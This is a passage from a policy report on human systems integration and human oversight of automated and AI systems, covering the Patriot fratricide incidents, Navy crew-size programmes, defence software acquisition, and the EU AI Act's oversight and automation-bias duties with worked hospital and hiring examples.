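A separate rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020), calls for end users to check features and usability frequently and "under defined operational conditions". The guidebook adds that the participants should be representative of the people who will use the system. So the hospital tests the alerts at night in a simulated ward, with eight patients per nurse and the usual interruptions. Permanent nurses receive 30 true alerts and reach 27 patients within half an hour, while agency nurses receive ten and reach four. Together they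 reach 31 of 40 patients, or 78%, just below the pass mark.

Forty alerts are too few to distinguish 78% from 80%, but the gap between the two groups is hard to attribute to chance. If the hospital had tested only permanent staff, who are easier to recruit, it would have measured 90% and gone ahead. The problem lies in the personnel and training domains, since the same screen worked well for most nurses. The project manager arranges for a permanent colleague to receive agency nurses' alerts, and the chief nurse and medical director allow the system to go live only after a second test.

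### Managing risk until retirement

Risk management begins with problems known from earlier systems and continues after delivery. Under the 2020 engineering instruction, somebody working for the programme manager must identify and manage human systems integration risks throughout the programme's life. The Department of Defense wants these risks listed with the programme's other risks, along with their effects on cost, schedule and performance. Otherwise, a manager who cuts training to save money may not realise the consequences.

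The hospital tracks three figures each month: alerts per night, the share of patients that nurses reach in time, and the doctor's hours. The chief nurse reviews any figure outside its limit. The hospital also needs to plan for the system's retirement. If it replaces the system after six years, many of its nurses will never have worked without alerts, so it may need extra staff during the changeover.

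### The instruction's present status, and other versions

The US government overhauled defence acquisition in 2025 and 2026, but the instruction is still in force. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, included it in early September 2026 with its original date and no recorded changes.

A new process for setting military requirements replaced the old one, known as JCIDS, on 15 January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The guidebook's advice that practitioners put their requirements into JCIDS documents is therefore out of date. The department also amended its general instruction on acquisition in April 2026.

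US defence acquisition reforms put speed first. A January 2026 notice on the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *warfighting acquisition system* page describes a move away from a "compliance-based process". The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives "portfolio acquisition executives" the authority to move money and quickly adjust a system's features. This could make trade-offs easier, because one official could pay for training out of savings on software. But an executive under pressure to deliver might see user research, such as three nights spent observing nurses, as an avoidable delay.

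Other organisations use variants of the process. SAE International's *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), a revision of the 2019 standard, numbers its requirements so that a buyer can select the ones that suit a contract. A hospital could likewise require its supplier to provide a task analysis without adopting the whole defence process.

NASA's version of human systems integration has no separate domains for manpower and personnel, but has one for operations and another for maintainability and supportability. This suits an agency whose small, highly selected crews may have to repair their equipment far from help. Britain's Ministry of Defence calls its process human factors integration. It begins with an analysis that lists human-related risks, assumptions and issues before designers commit to a design.

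### What AI changes

The steps above assume that a system's behaviour stays the same between one approved version and the next. The National Academies found that most earlier work on military requirements made this assumption because it dealt with software that follows fixed rules. Such software behaves consistently even when it performs badly, so testers can establish when it meets a requirement. A system that learned from data can fail on inputs only slightly different from its training data, and its designers may not know where it will start to fail. People then have to take on tasks that the original task analysis left out, such as noticing when the system is in a situation it can't handle.

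Performance can also shift when nobody has changed the software. "Concept drift" means that the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answers changes over time. Suppose the hospital starts admitting sicker patients and alerts rise from 40 a night to 55. The doctor's workload goes from 9.3 hours to about 10.6, above the limit, although the design, staffing and training are still as the managers approved them. The hospital would notice because it tracks the doctor's workload, but a buyer that monitored only the model's accuracy might not.

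The National Academies proposed several additions to the process:

- Users should test each software update before its release, particularly if it changes what they see or how the system behaves. The tests could measure how easily people anticipate and detect unexpected behaviour.
- Organisations should keep a record of the system's errors and surprises, and analyse it regularly.
- They should work out which other processes would suffer if the AI system failed or got worse.
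- The US Air Force should create a workforce for AI maintenance, as it has for aircraft, to look after data, check accuracy and decide when a model needs retraining.

The last proposal belongs to the manpower domain, and buyers could easily miss it because vendors often promise that AI systems will save staff. In the hospital, it might require a half-time data analyst and a few hours of a senior nurse's time each week.

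If the full night-time test takes 100 staff hours and the supplier updates the model monthly, testing every update would take 1,200 hours a year, twice the time the hospital used for the initial training. The hospital would have to reserve the full test for important changes, but the National Academies acknowledged that somebody still has to define which changes are important. The hospital also depends on the supplier to tell it what has changed, so its contract should require notice of updates. Later, in February 2025, the Pentagon published separate guidance on testing AI-enabled systems during development.

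Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, address the problem of turning "human control" into something engineers can test. They work at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, and draw on four years of work by a NATO research group, but their paper is not British policy. The group divides control into six dimensions: freedom to choose among possible actions, the ability to change the system's behaviour, enough time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. In the hospital's original design, staff had the first two because they could override any alert, but the doctor did not have enough time.

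For each dimension, the NATO group drafted template requirements with blanks for the project to fill in. One requires enough information for a trained person to predict the system's behaviour with "[sufficient accuracy]". The hospital might specify that, after training, nurses must correctly judge in nine out of ten test cases whether a score is reliable. The templates help by showing which number is missing, but each project has to do the harder work of finding a defensible number itself.

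Boardman and McNeish also want programmes to treat the loss of appropriate human involvement as a risk in itself, and to review function allocation regularly. They describe development, testing and use as a continuous cycle, and consider user feedback especially important after retraining or a move to a new setting. When events move too fast for a person to supervise, or there are too many systems to watch, people may have to exercise control in advance by limiting what the system can do. For example, a hospital could let the software order a blood test on its own but never start antibiotics.

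Milestone approval fits this cycle poorly because it depends on the design being finished at some point. The chief nurse and medical director could instead approve the system within stated limits, such as a maximum number of alerts per night and a named version of the model. If the system went outside those limits, their approval would lapse until they had reviewed the staffing, training and design again.

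## What happened when defence programmes were required to use human systems integration

The US Army has formally required human systems integration planning since 1985, and the Navy later introduced its own rules. Some programmes did the work early and designed their systems around the results. Others, including Patriot, produced assessments that overlooked or played down the most serious problems.

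### The Patriot missile system in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects objects and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where the sky was more crowded and the software was more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for people to handle every step, so crews switched it on. After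 the war, the Army was confident in the automation and cut both the experience level of its crews and their training.

In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence system destroyed a British Tornado jet after its software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew were allowed to fire in self-defence and had less than ten seconds to decide. They could see the classification on their screens and could stop the engagement. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but the crew's training had not covered this.

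Commanders wanted to double-check targets before firing again, so they had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries under its command were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found none, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

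The two incidents killed three airmen. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

The Army's figure of 18% is these two incidents divided by the 11 engagements that US Patriot units fought in the invasion, the other nine of which destroyed ballistic missiles. It is therefore the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft, which is much higher than the risk to any one aircraft flying past a battery. The figure is also imprecise, since a 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 11 runs from about 2% to 52%. The Army still had good reason to act on it, because both errors came from a weakness that tests had already revealed.

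### Twenty years of assessments

After the war, the Army official responsible for Patriot's requirements asked how 20 years of MANPRINT work had missed the problems. Hawley (2007) reviewed the assessments and test reports to find out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. MANPRINT began after Patriot entered service, so it could not have shaped the original design, but specialists had assessed many upgrades since.

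The specialists had mostly examined controls, displays and symbols, and asked users for their opinions. These methods suited a system that people operated by hand, but they did not change as upgrades turned operators into supervisors of an automatic process. Problems like those of 2003 began to appear in test results, but the specialists raised no alarm. They never discussed in their reports whether crews could still control the system effectively or had enough expertise to do so. When human performance problems did come up, people in the programme usually dismissed them as training matters to fix later, and fixed few of them.

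Hawley blames the structure of the work as well as the people doing it. MANPRINT divided human issues into domains but provided no way to coordinate them, so nobody was responsible for training problems that automation created. Testers classified soldiers' performance as a support issue, not as part of system performance. They assumed that operators would compensate for the software's classification errors and never checked whether they did. The Army's independent evaluator could demand a repair plan for faulty hardware, but it could only report a training problem to the training commands, which did not have to reply.

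Hawley is not an impartial judge, because he had warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But others reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, recommended in 2004 that operators have more control and harder training, and the Army's own board criticised the crews' "rote drills".

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting the Army added, called Weapon Safe, that prevents Patriot from firing without an operator's explicit consent. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in a 2006 test of software meant to fix the problems of 2003, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft. The MANPRINT team came under heavy pressure to support the software's release, and the request for release took little account of the human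 performance results. More than a decade after the war, Hawley still saw similar errors when tests departed from the script. Training had increased little, and crews moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

### Crew sizes on four Navy ships

The Navy's main problem was cost. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, puts operating and support at about 65% of a ship's lifetime cost and personnel at about half of that, so crews account for roughly a third of the total. Navy analyses found that by the second major milestone, early decisions had fixed about 85% of the lifetime cost, although the Navy had spent less than 10% of it. An analysis of which tasks need sailors is therefore most useful before that milestone.

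GAO compared four programmes:

| Ship | Use of human systems integration | Crew goal |
|---|---|---|
| DD(X) destroyer | Extensive, from the start | 95 to 150, later relaxed to 125 to 175 (older destroyer: 365) |
| T-AKE cargo ship | Partial | None; 172 expected (older ships under the same command: 182 to 215) |
| JCC(X) command ship | Very limited, with most work left for the next phase | None |
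| LHA(R) amphibious assault ship | Very limited, with most work left for the next phase | No more than the older ship's 1,230 or so |

The Navy made the destroyer's crew size a "key performance parameter", a requirement so important that failing to meet it can end a programme, so the destroyer's managers had to account for crew size at programme reviews. Competing contractors had to submit a human systems integration plan, and the later design contract capped the crew at 175. GAO estimated that a crew of 150 would save about $600 million per ship over 35 years, or more than $18 billion for 32 ships, but the Navy built only three.

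On the cargo ship, designers applied the method to moving goods on board but not to transferring them to other ships at sea, which was the ship's main job and took many people. The transfer equipment had to match the rest of the fleet's, so the programme could not redesign it alone. The command ship's planners never used the method to work out how many command staff the ship should carry. The Navy cancelled the ship, partly because its estimated crew was too large.

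GAO found four causes for the differences. Policy let managers decide when and how thoroughly to do the work. Managers had an incentive to keep the purchase price down, even if the ship then needed more sailors for decades. The offices that promoted human systems integration could advise programmes but not compel them. Finally, existing rules made it hard to change how crews worked. The destroyer programme wanted to run flight operations with 15 people, but needed about 18 months to change the policies that required 48. Commanders had little reason to push for such changes, because the Navy paid sailors from central accounts and ships' officers could regard them as free.

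GAO's measure of success has a weakness, because a smaller crew isn't necessarily better. The destroyer's crew-size target depended on immature technology for jobs such as damage control, and if that technology had failed, a small crew would have had more work in an emergency. Human systems integration is supposed to find the right number of people, which will sometimes be more than budget officials want.

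GAO recommended that the Navy require an assessment while it was still comparing design concepts, use the results to set a binding crew goal for managers, and update the assessment before each later milestone. It also recommended that the Navy clarify how its new human systems integration directorate would certify ships, and set up a process for revising rules that blocked labour-saving ideas. The Defense Department agreed, and GAO has closed all five recommendations as implemented. The Navy put the assessments into its policy, gave the directorate authority to certify ships and began setting crew requirements for new ones. These rule changes don't show whether later crews were the right size or performed better.

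### Ten software programmes

A more recent paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026), looks for patterns across ten defence software programmes. It scores each programme on five equally weighted dimensions. The first four (D1 to D4) cover how the department buys the software and how the contractor builds it, based on signs such as the acquisition pathway, the contract type and regular sessions with users. The fifth (D5) covers the result, namely whether the software is usable and whether people adopt it willingly or work around it.

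Programmes with higher scores on D1 to D4 tended to score higher on D5. The top three overall were TITAN (an Army intelligence ground station), KRADOS (an Air Force planning system) and the Army's soldier headset programme. All three used newer acquisition pathways and flexible contracts. DCGS-A, an Army intelligence system, ranked near the bottom, and it frustrated users so much that they preferred commercial tools. The Army's artillery software, AFATDS, did well on results with more traditional contractors. MANPRINT specialists took part in its development, and soldiers tried the software repeatedly while developers could still change it.

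The evidence is thin. One person, a strategy consultant to defence contractors, scored ten programmes, most of them from the Army, using press releases, articles and public reports. New programmes may look better because nobody has yet used them widely enough to document their faults. The headset would probably have scored worse on results before a new contractor took it over, so the ranking also depends on when the programmes were scored. The method also produces part of the link between newer pathways and higher totals, because programmes earn points for using a newer pathway. The link between D1 to D4 and D5 is not circular in this way, but Ratanaphruks presents it only as an association.

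### Why policy did not become practice

The paper also gives three likely reasons, drawn from earlier literature, why programmes don't follow human systems integration policy. The scores don't test these reasons, but the older cases give some support to each.

One reason is that if a request for bids doesn't mention human factors, a company that includes user research will look more expensive than a rival that leaves it out. The contracts for the Navy's destroyer included terms on crew size and human systems integration, and the contractors did that work. On the command ship, one contractor wrote in its crew study that it had "very limited funding" and no contact with potential users.

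Milestone reviews are often far apart, while software developers make design decisions every week, so changes may be too expensive by the time users see the system. Hawley calls this problem an "irreversible waterfall", in which most evaluation takes place when the design is nearly complete.

The remaining explanation is organisational. Traditional contractors tend to put human factors engineers in compliance departments, where they have little influence on design. The Patriot case suggests that government has the same problem, since its evaluators could identify a training failure but could not make anyone respond.

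Programmes could easily satisfy a general duty on paper when nobody had the contract terms, money and authority to enforce it, which is an argument for writing human factors into procurement. The policy still had some value, because the destroyer and AFATDS did well under the same rules as weaker programmes. Their managers may have cared more about human factors, in which case copying their contract terms would achieve less than these cases suggest. None of the three studies can rule that out, and none compares programmes under the mandate with similar ones outside it.

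### What the 2025 reform may change

The Pentagon's 2025 acquisition reform leaves the human systems integration instruction in force, and some of its changes address the obstacles above. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for all software development. The pathway requires regular contact with users, but only 82 of more than 2,000 programmes were using it, according to the Atlantic Council. The Department of War also plans to make feedback from troops a formal factor in contract renewals, which would give contractors a commercial reason to care about usability. It wants programme managers to stay in their posts longer, so more would still be there when users discover the faults. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) presents human systems integration as compatible with the reform.

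Other changes could weaken the practice. The strategy favours equipment that arrives sooner "even when they do not meet every requirement", and limits on workload or crew size would be tempting to waive. It replaces the formal analysis of alternatives, where GAO wanted crew needs assessed, with experiments and demonstrations. These could be more informative than a paper study if ordinary crews take part, but a demonstration by the supplier's experts would show little about staffing or training. The strategy also returns most oversight of testing to the armed services, makes technical experts accountable to programme leaders and expects them to help reduce testing. The department says this will balance speed with safety. On Patriot, though, specialists were already under pressure to approve a system with known problems, and the reform could make it harder for specialists to refuse.

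Much will depend on what the department accepts as feedback. Patriot's assessors collected many opinions through questionnaires, but operators who were new to a function often did not know what they were missing. Even a crew that likes a system may fail to notice that it has mistaken an aircraft for a missile.

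## Human oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies much more widely than the US defence rules, which bind the government's own programmes. It covers private companies and public bodies that sell or use "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those whose uses can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. A company can't avoid the label by having a person approve each output. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for.

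### When the duties apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the human oversight duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

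In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the legislators explain that late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies were raising the cost of compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the one on human oversight. The European Commission has also not yet issued its guidance on the requirements. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and in them the Commission promises further guidelines on the duties.

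The delay has effects beyond the new start date because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, until their design changes significantly. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a model before that date, it may keep selling the model unchanged. A retailer could buy a CV-sorting system in 2029 and have no high-risk duties, provided that the supplier first sold it in 2027 and has not changed the design. Because the exemption depends on the software's design, the retailer could halve the number of people checking the results without losing the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

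For regulated products, the amendments also allow the Commission to limit some duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. These duties include those in Article 14, on human oversight, but not those in Article 26, on deployers. The Commission must specify the cases where limits apply by 2 August 2027. Machinery moves from the Act's main regime to its own regulation. The amendments left the wording of Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 unchanged.

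### What Article 14 requires

The Act doesn't sort its requirements into process, design and performance, but the distinction shows what an inspector could check.

| Part of Article 14 | Requirement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Design, with a performance goal but no measure |
| Paragraph 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Performance goal without a measure |
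| Paragraph 3(a) | The provider builds oversight measures into the system where technically feasible | Design |
| Paragraph 3(b) | The provider identifies measures for the deployer to carry out | Process |
| Paragraph 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Performance, without a pass mark |
| Paragraph 4(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Performance, without a pass mark |
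| Paragraph 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Performance, without a pass mark |
| Paragraph 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Mainly design |
| Paragraph 4(e) | Overseers can intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | Design |
| Paragraph 5 | Two people verify each remote biometric identification | Process |

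Paragraph 2 covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore partly a last defence against risks the designers failed to remove, the job Bainbridge thought automation left people least prepared to do.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For a hiring system, the provider might build in a button that restores a rejected applicant, or specify that a second recruiter must check a sample of rejections. The provider has to identify any measure of either kind before selling the system, although it may never have seen the office where the recruiters work.

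The first three abilities in paragraph 4 concern what overseers know or understand, so a company could demonstrate them only by testing people. However, the Act requires only that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to have them. A provider might argue that a clear manual enables understanding even if no overseer reads it.

The last two abilities in paragraph 4, overriding the system's output and stopping the system, are easier to inspect because an inspector can test whether the control works. However, the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had a working control but too little time to use it. Paragraph 4 doesn't mention time or workload, although paragraph 3's reference to context gives a regulator some basis for asking about them.

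Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, such as identifying someone by comparing their face with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 sets a number of staff. The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception may remove the second check where people need it most, because a wrong match in those fields could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

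The second check also adds less if both people start from the machine's suggestion, because they are likely to make the same mistakes even if they work separately.

### Risk management and instructions

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. When choosing measures to reduce risks in use, the provider must consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, as well as the likely context of use. Where appropriate, it must also offer training. The duty to consider the deployer and context is the closest the Act comes to the "target audience description" in US defence programmes. On this wording, a provider that expects tired night staff or temporary recruiters to use its system should design for them.

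Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and thresholds the provider has defined in advance. It doesn't require users to take part in the tests, so a provider could test the model's accuracy thoroughly without finding out whether anyone can supervise the model.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use its output. It also requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances in which it may create risks. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids to interpretation. In the hospital example, they would be the natural place to warn that scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit. These design and documentation requirements give deployers the information they need to plan training, but don't ensure that they plan it.

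### What deployers must do

Article 26 contains the main duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The central duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers parts of the personnel and training domains of human systems integration. "Support" could also include enough time and colleagues, but the Act doesn't define it. The article's next paragraph leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A regulator who wanted more reviewers on a shift would have to argue that "support" requires them despite that freedom.

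Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. They must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and must tell applicants when such a system is involved in decisions about them. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. These are mostly process requirements, and they are useful because a record of what staff did with the system's recommendations is the easiest evidence to obtain on whether oversight works.

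Compliance with the duty to assign competent people is harder to check. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person understands the system or has time to look at it.

### What remains of the AI literacy duty

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The amended text is fairly clear, although law firms' summaries disagree about how much of that duty remains. Providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, taking account of their knowledge and experience, the context of use and the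 people affected. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

The duty on companies is therefore still binding, but weaker. The Commission and the member states have a separate duty to help companies fulfil it. Legislators made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. According to the *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, companies need no certificates, standard courses or AI officer. The regulator still advises them to document their measures, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if somebody suffers harm.

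Before it was amended, Article 4 was close to a performance requirement, since it concerned what staff knew. It is now a process requirement, which is reasonable for a bakery whose staff use a chatbot to write advertisements. It would be a poor rule on its own for people who supervise medical or hiring systems, but Article 26 still requires them to have the "necessary" competence. Cabral (2025), writing on the blog EU Law Analysis before the amendment, stressed that the two duties are distinct. A company that sends its recruiters on a general AI course may satisfy Article 4 without having prepared them to oversee its hiring system.

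### What it means to enable awareness of a bias

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier write that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They know of no other EU duty to make people aware of one, so courts have no close precedent to follow. The Act also gives providers no guidance on how to create this awareness.

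Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will settle for the easiest measure, a notice telling users that people tend to over-rely on AI. They argue that a notice isn't enough because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, and the word "effectively" has no meaning if nobody checks whether a measure made people more aware. On their reading, the provider must take measures that actually make automation bias less likely.

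Laux and Ruschemeier's reading fits the purpose of Article 14 better than one that accepts notices alone, and there is some reason to doubt that notices work. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the silent defects despite a warning in the instructions. A provider could still reasonably object that the legislators could have required a reduction in automation bias, but instead wrote that overseers must be "enabled" to remain aware of it. Because a breach can bring a substantial fine, companies can fairly expect to know in advance what would count as one. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the weak wording may reflect uncertainty in the research about the bias's causes and remedies.

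The scholars' second concern is who should act on automation bias. Research links the bias to the interface, but also to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability and the social environment, most of which the deployer controls. But Article 14 addresses only providers, and Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the two together, so that "necessary competence, training and authority" includes awareness of the bias, and deployers are responsible for the causes they control. This is a plausible interpretation, but still an interpretation. The Commission's guidelines, which under the amended Act must now cover Article 26, could settle the point sooner than a court.

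Too much suspicion of a system's outputs also causes errors. Because the Act names over-reliance and no other bias, providers may design systems that encourage people to override good outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted some extra human error to keep humans in charge of decisions, but the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences.

Awareness is also hard to prove because it is a state of mind, and a single bad decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused it. Experiments could show that a particular arrangement tends to produce the bias, but repeating them for each legal case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information that overseers received and the time they spent on each decision.

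Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker, whose work Laux and Ruschemeier draw on, instead define effectiveness by what overseers detect. They treat oversight as signal detection, the task of telling inaccurate or unfair outputs from sound ones. This lets evaluators count hits and false alarms, as in the earlier calculation of when review removes more errors than it adds, but it works only where people agree on which outputs are wrong.

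### The Spanish supervisor's answer

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a practical guide to Article 14 for companies (AESIA, 2025). It came out of a pilot scheme in which companies and regulators worked together on compliance. The guide isn't binding, and the agency plans to update it to reflect the 2026 amendments.

To counter automation bias, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes. The provider builds the mode in, and the deployer uses it to train staff and to test them before the system goes live. In one example, an insulin pump system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the right dose. In another, an official has to notice that a proposed payment doesn't fit a family's income and needs. AESIA wants this mode confined to test environments, because deliberate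 mistakes in live use could cause real errors.

This largely avoids having to prove a state of mind, because it measures what people do. It also divides the work sensibly, since the provider knows how the system fails and the deployer can test its own staff. The guide adds that training should include an assessment of what people have learned, and that the insulin system's users need particular attention whenever a new version arrives. The guide also calls for a record of both the system's proposal and the person's final decision.

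The guide doesn't specify how many forced errors to use, what share of them staff should catch, or what to do if they catch too few. Its 32-item documentation checklist includes a manual for the forced-error function but not the results of using it, so a company could follow the checklist and never learn that its reviewers had failed.

AESIA's advice on the level of autonomy is more doubtful. For high-risk uses, its guide generally recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. It discourages reviewing actions afterwards because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. That concern is sound for an insulin dose, but people tend to stop paying attention when they have to approve hundreds of mostly correct outputs, and the guide sets no limit on how many a reviewer should handle.

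### A hiring case

In a hypothetical example, a retailer uses CV-sorting software to screen 2,000 applications a week. The system recommends rejecting 1,600, including 80 from suitable applicants. Two recruiters check every rejection, as AESIA would advise. Each has 20 hours a week for the task, which allows a minute and a half per rejection.

The provider has supplied an explanation of each score, an on-screen notice about automation bias, a button to restore applicants and a switch that halts rejections. Its instructions warn that the system underrates people with career breaks. The retailer has trained both recruiters and given them authority to overrule the system. If a notice is enough to enable awareness of automation bias, both companies appear to comply.

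The retailer then runs a forced-error test with 400 old applications, in which the system wrongly rejects 40 suitable people. The retailer repeats the test with a new set of applications and twice as much time.

| Time per application | Suitable applicants rescued | Correct rejections overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18 of 360 (5%) |
| 3 minutes | 24 of 40 (60%) | 18 of 360 (5%) |

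The first result is a warning that oversight isn't effective, on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading. The second suggests what is at fault. The interface was the same both times, so the extra time probably explains most of the improvement, although practice may have helped. The retailer controls how much time recruiters have. Giving every rejection three minutes would take 80 hours a week, or two more recruiters working the same hours. Whether Article 26 obliges the retailer to pay for them depends on whether "necessary support" includes time. No court has decided this, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

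If recruiters did as well in live work as in the tests, they would rescue 24 of the 80 suitable applicants each week at the faster pace and 48 at the slower one. At either pace, they would also overturn about 76 correct rejections, each leading to a wasted interview. Review at the faster pace is therefore worthwhile only if losing a suitable applicant is more than about three times as bad as a wasted interview. At the slower pace, the threshold is about 1.6 times, before counting the extra wages. The retailer pays for the interviews while the applicant loses the job, so they would probably weigh these errors differently. Recruiters would probably do worse in live work than in the tests, because they know when they are being tested and because errors were twice as common in the tests as in real work.

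Suppose a rejected applicant complains that the recruiters simply followed the machine. The retailer's records show that they confirmed 99% of its rejections. This rate alone doesn't prove the complaint, because the system was right 95% of the time and even perfect reviewers would have confirmed that share. Time stamps showing that the recruiters spent five seconds on each file would be stronger evidence, if the system recorded them and the retailer still had the logs.

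Fairness is harder to test. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, the provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's target. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so a recruiter who accepts the list may be over-relying on the system or may reasonably think the numbers are too small to be meaningful. The provider's target is also not decisive, because the overseer has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has so far relied more on context than on statistics.

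If the same rates held for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A recruiter who looks at one file at a time would never see that pattern, and a forced-error test built from single files wouldn't reveal it either. The retailer would have to give someone the separate job of monitoring the totals and the authority to suspend the system.

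## European and international technical standards

The AI Act doesn't give the retailer or its software supplier figures for how much time reviewers need or what share of errors they should catch. Technical standards usually provide such figures, or at least methods for choosing them. Because a provider that follows a harmonised standard gains the presumption of conformity, the engineers and officials who write the standard on human oversight will decide much of what Article 14 means in practice.

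### From request to legal force

The process starts with a request from the European Commission. In the current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including human oversight. CENELEC handles electrical engineering, and CEN handles most other fields. They can decline a request, but they accepted the original 2023 version of this one.

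The standard on human oversight must cover every element of Article 14 and, where applicable, contain "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for checking them. An annex must show which clauses support which legal requirements and list any requirements the standard does not cover, so a company can use it to see how far the presumption of conformity extends.

The request covers the provider's duties but not the deployer's duties under Article 26. Even an excellent standard would therefore not create a presumption that the retailer has assigned enough competent recruiters. The request also refers to a section for special instructions on sector-specific rules for human oversight, but that section contains none. The drafters could therefore write one general text covering both hiring software and surgical robots.

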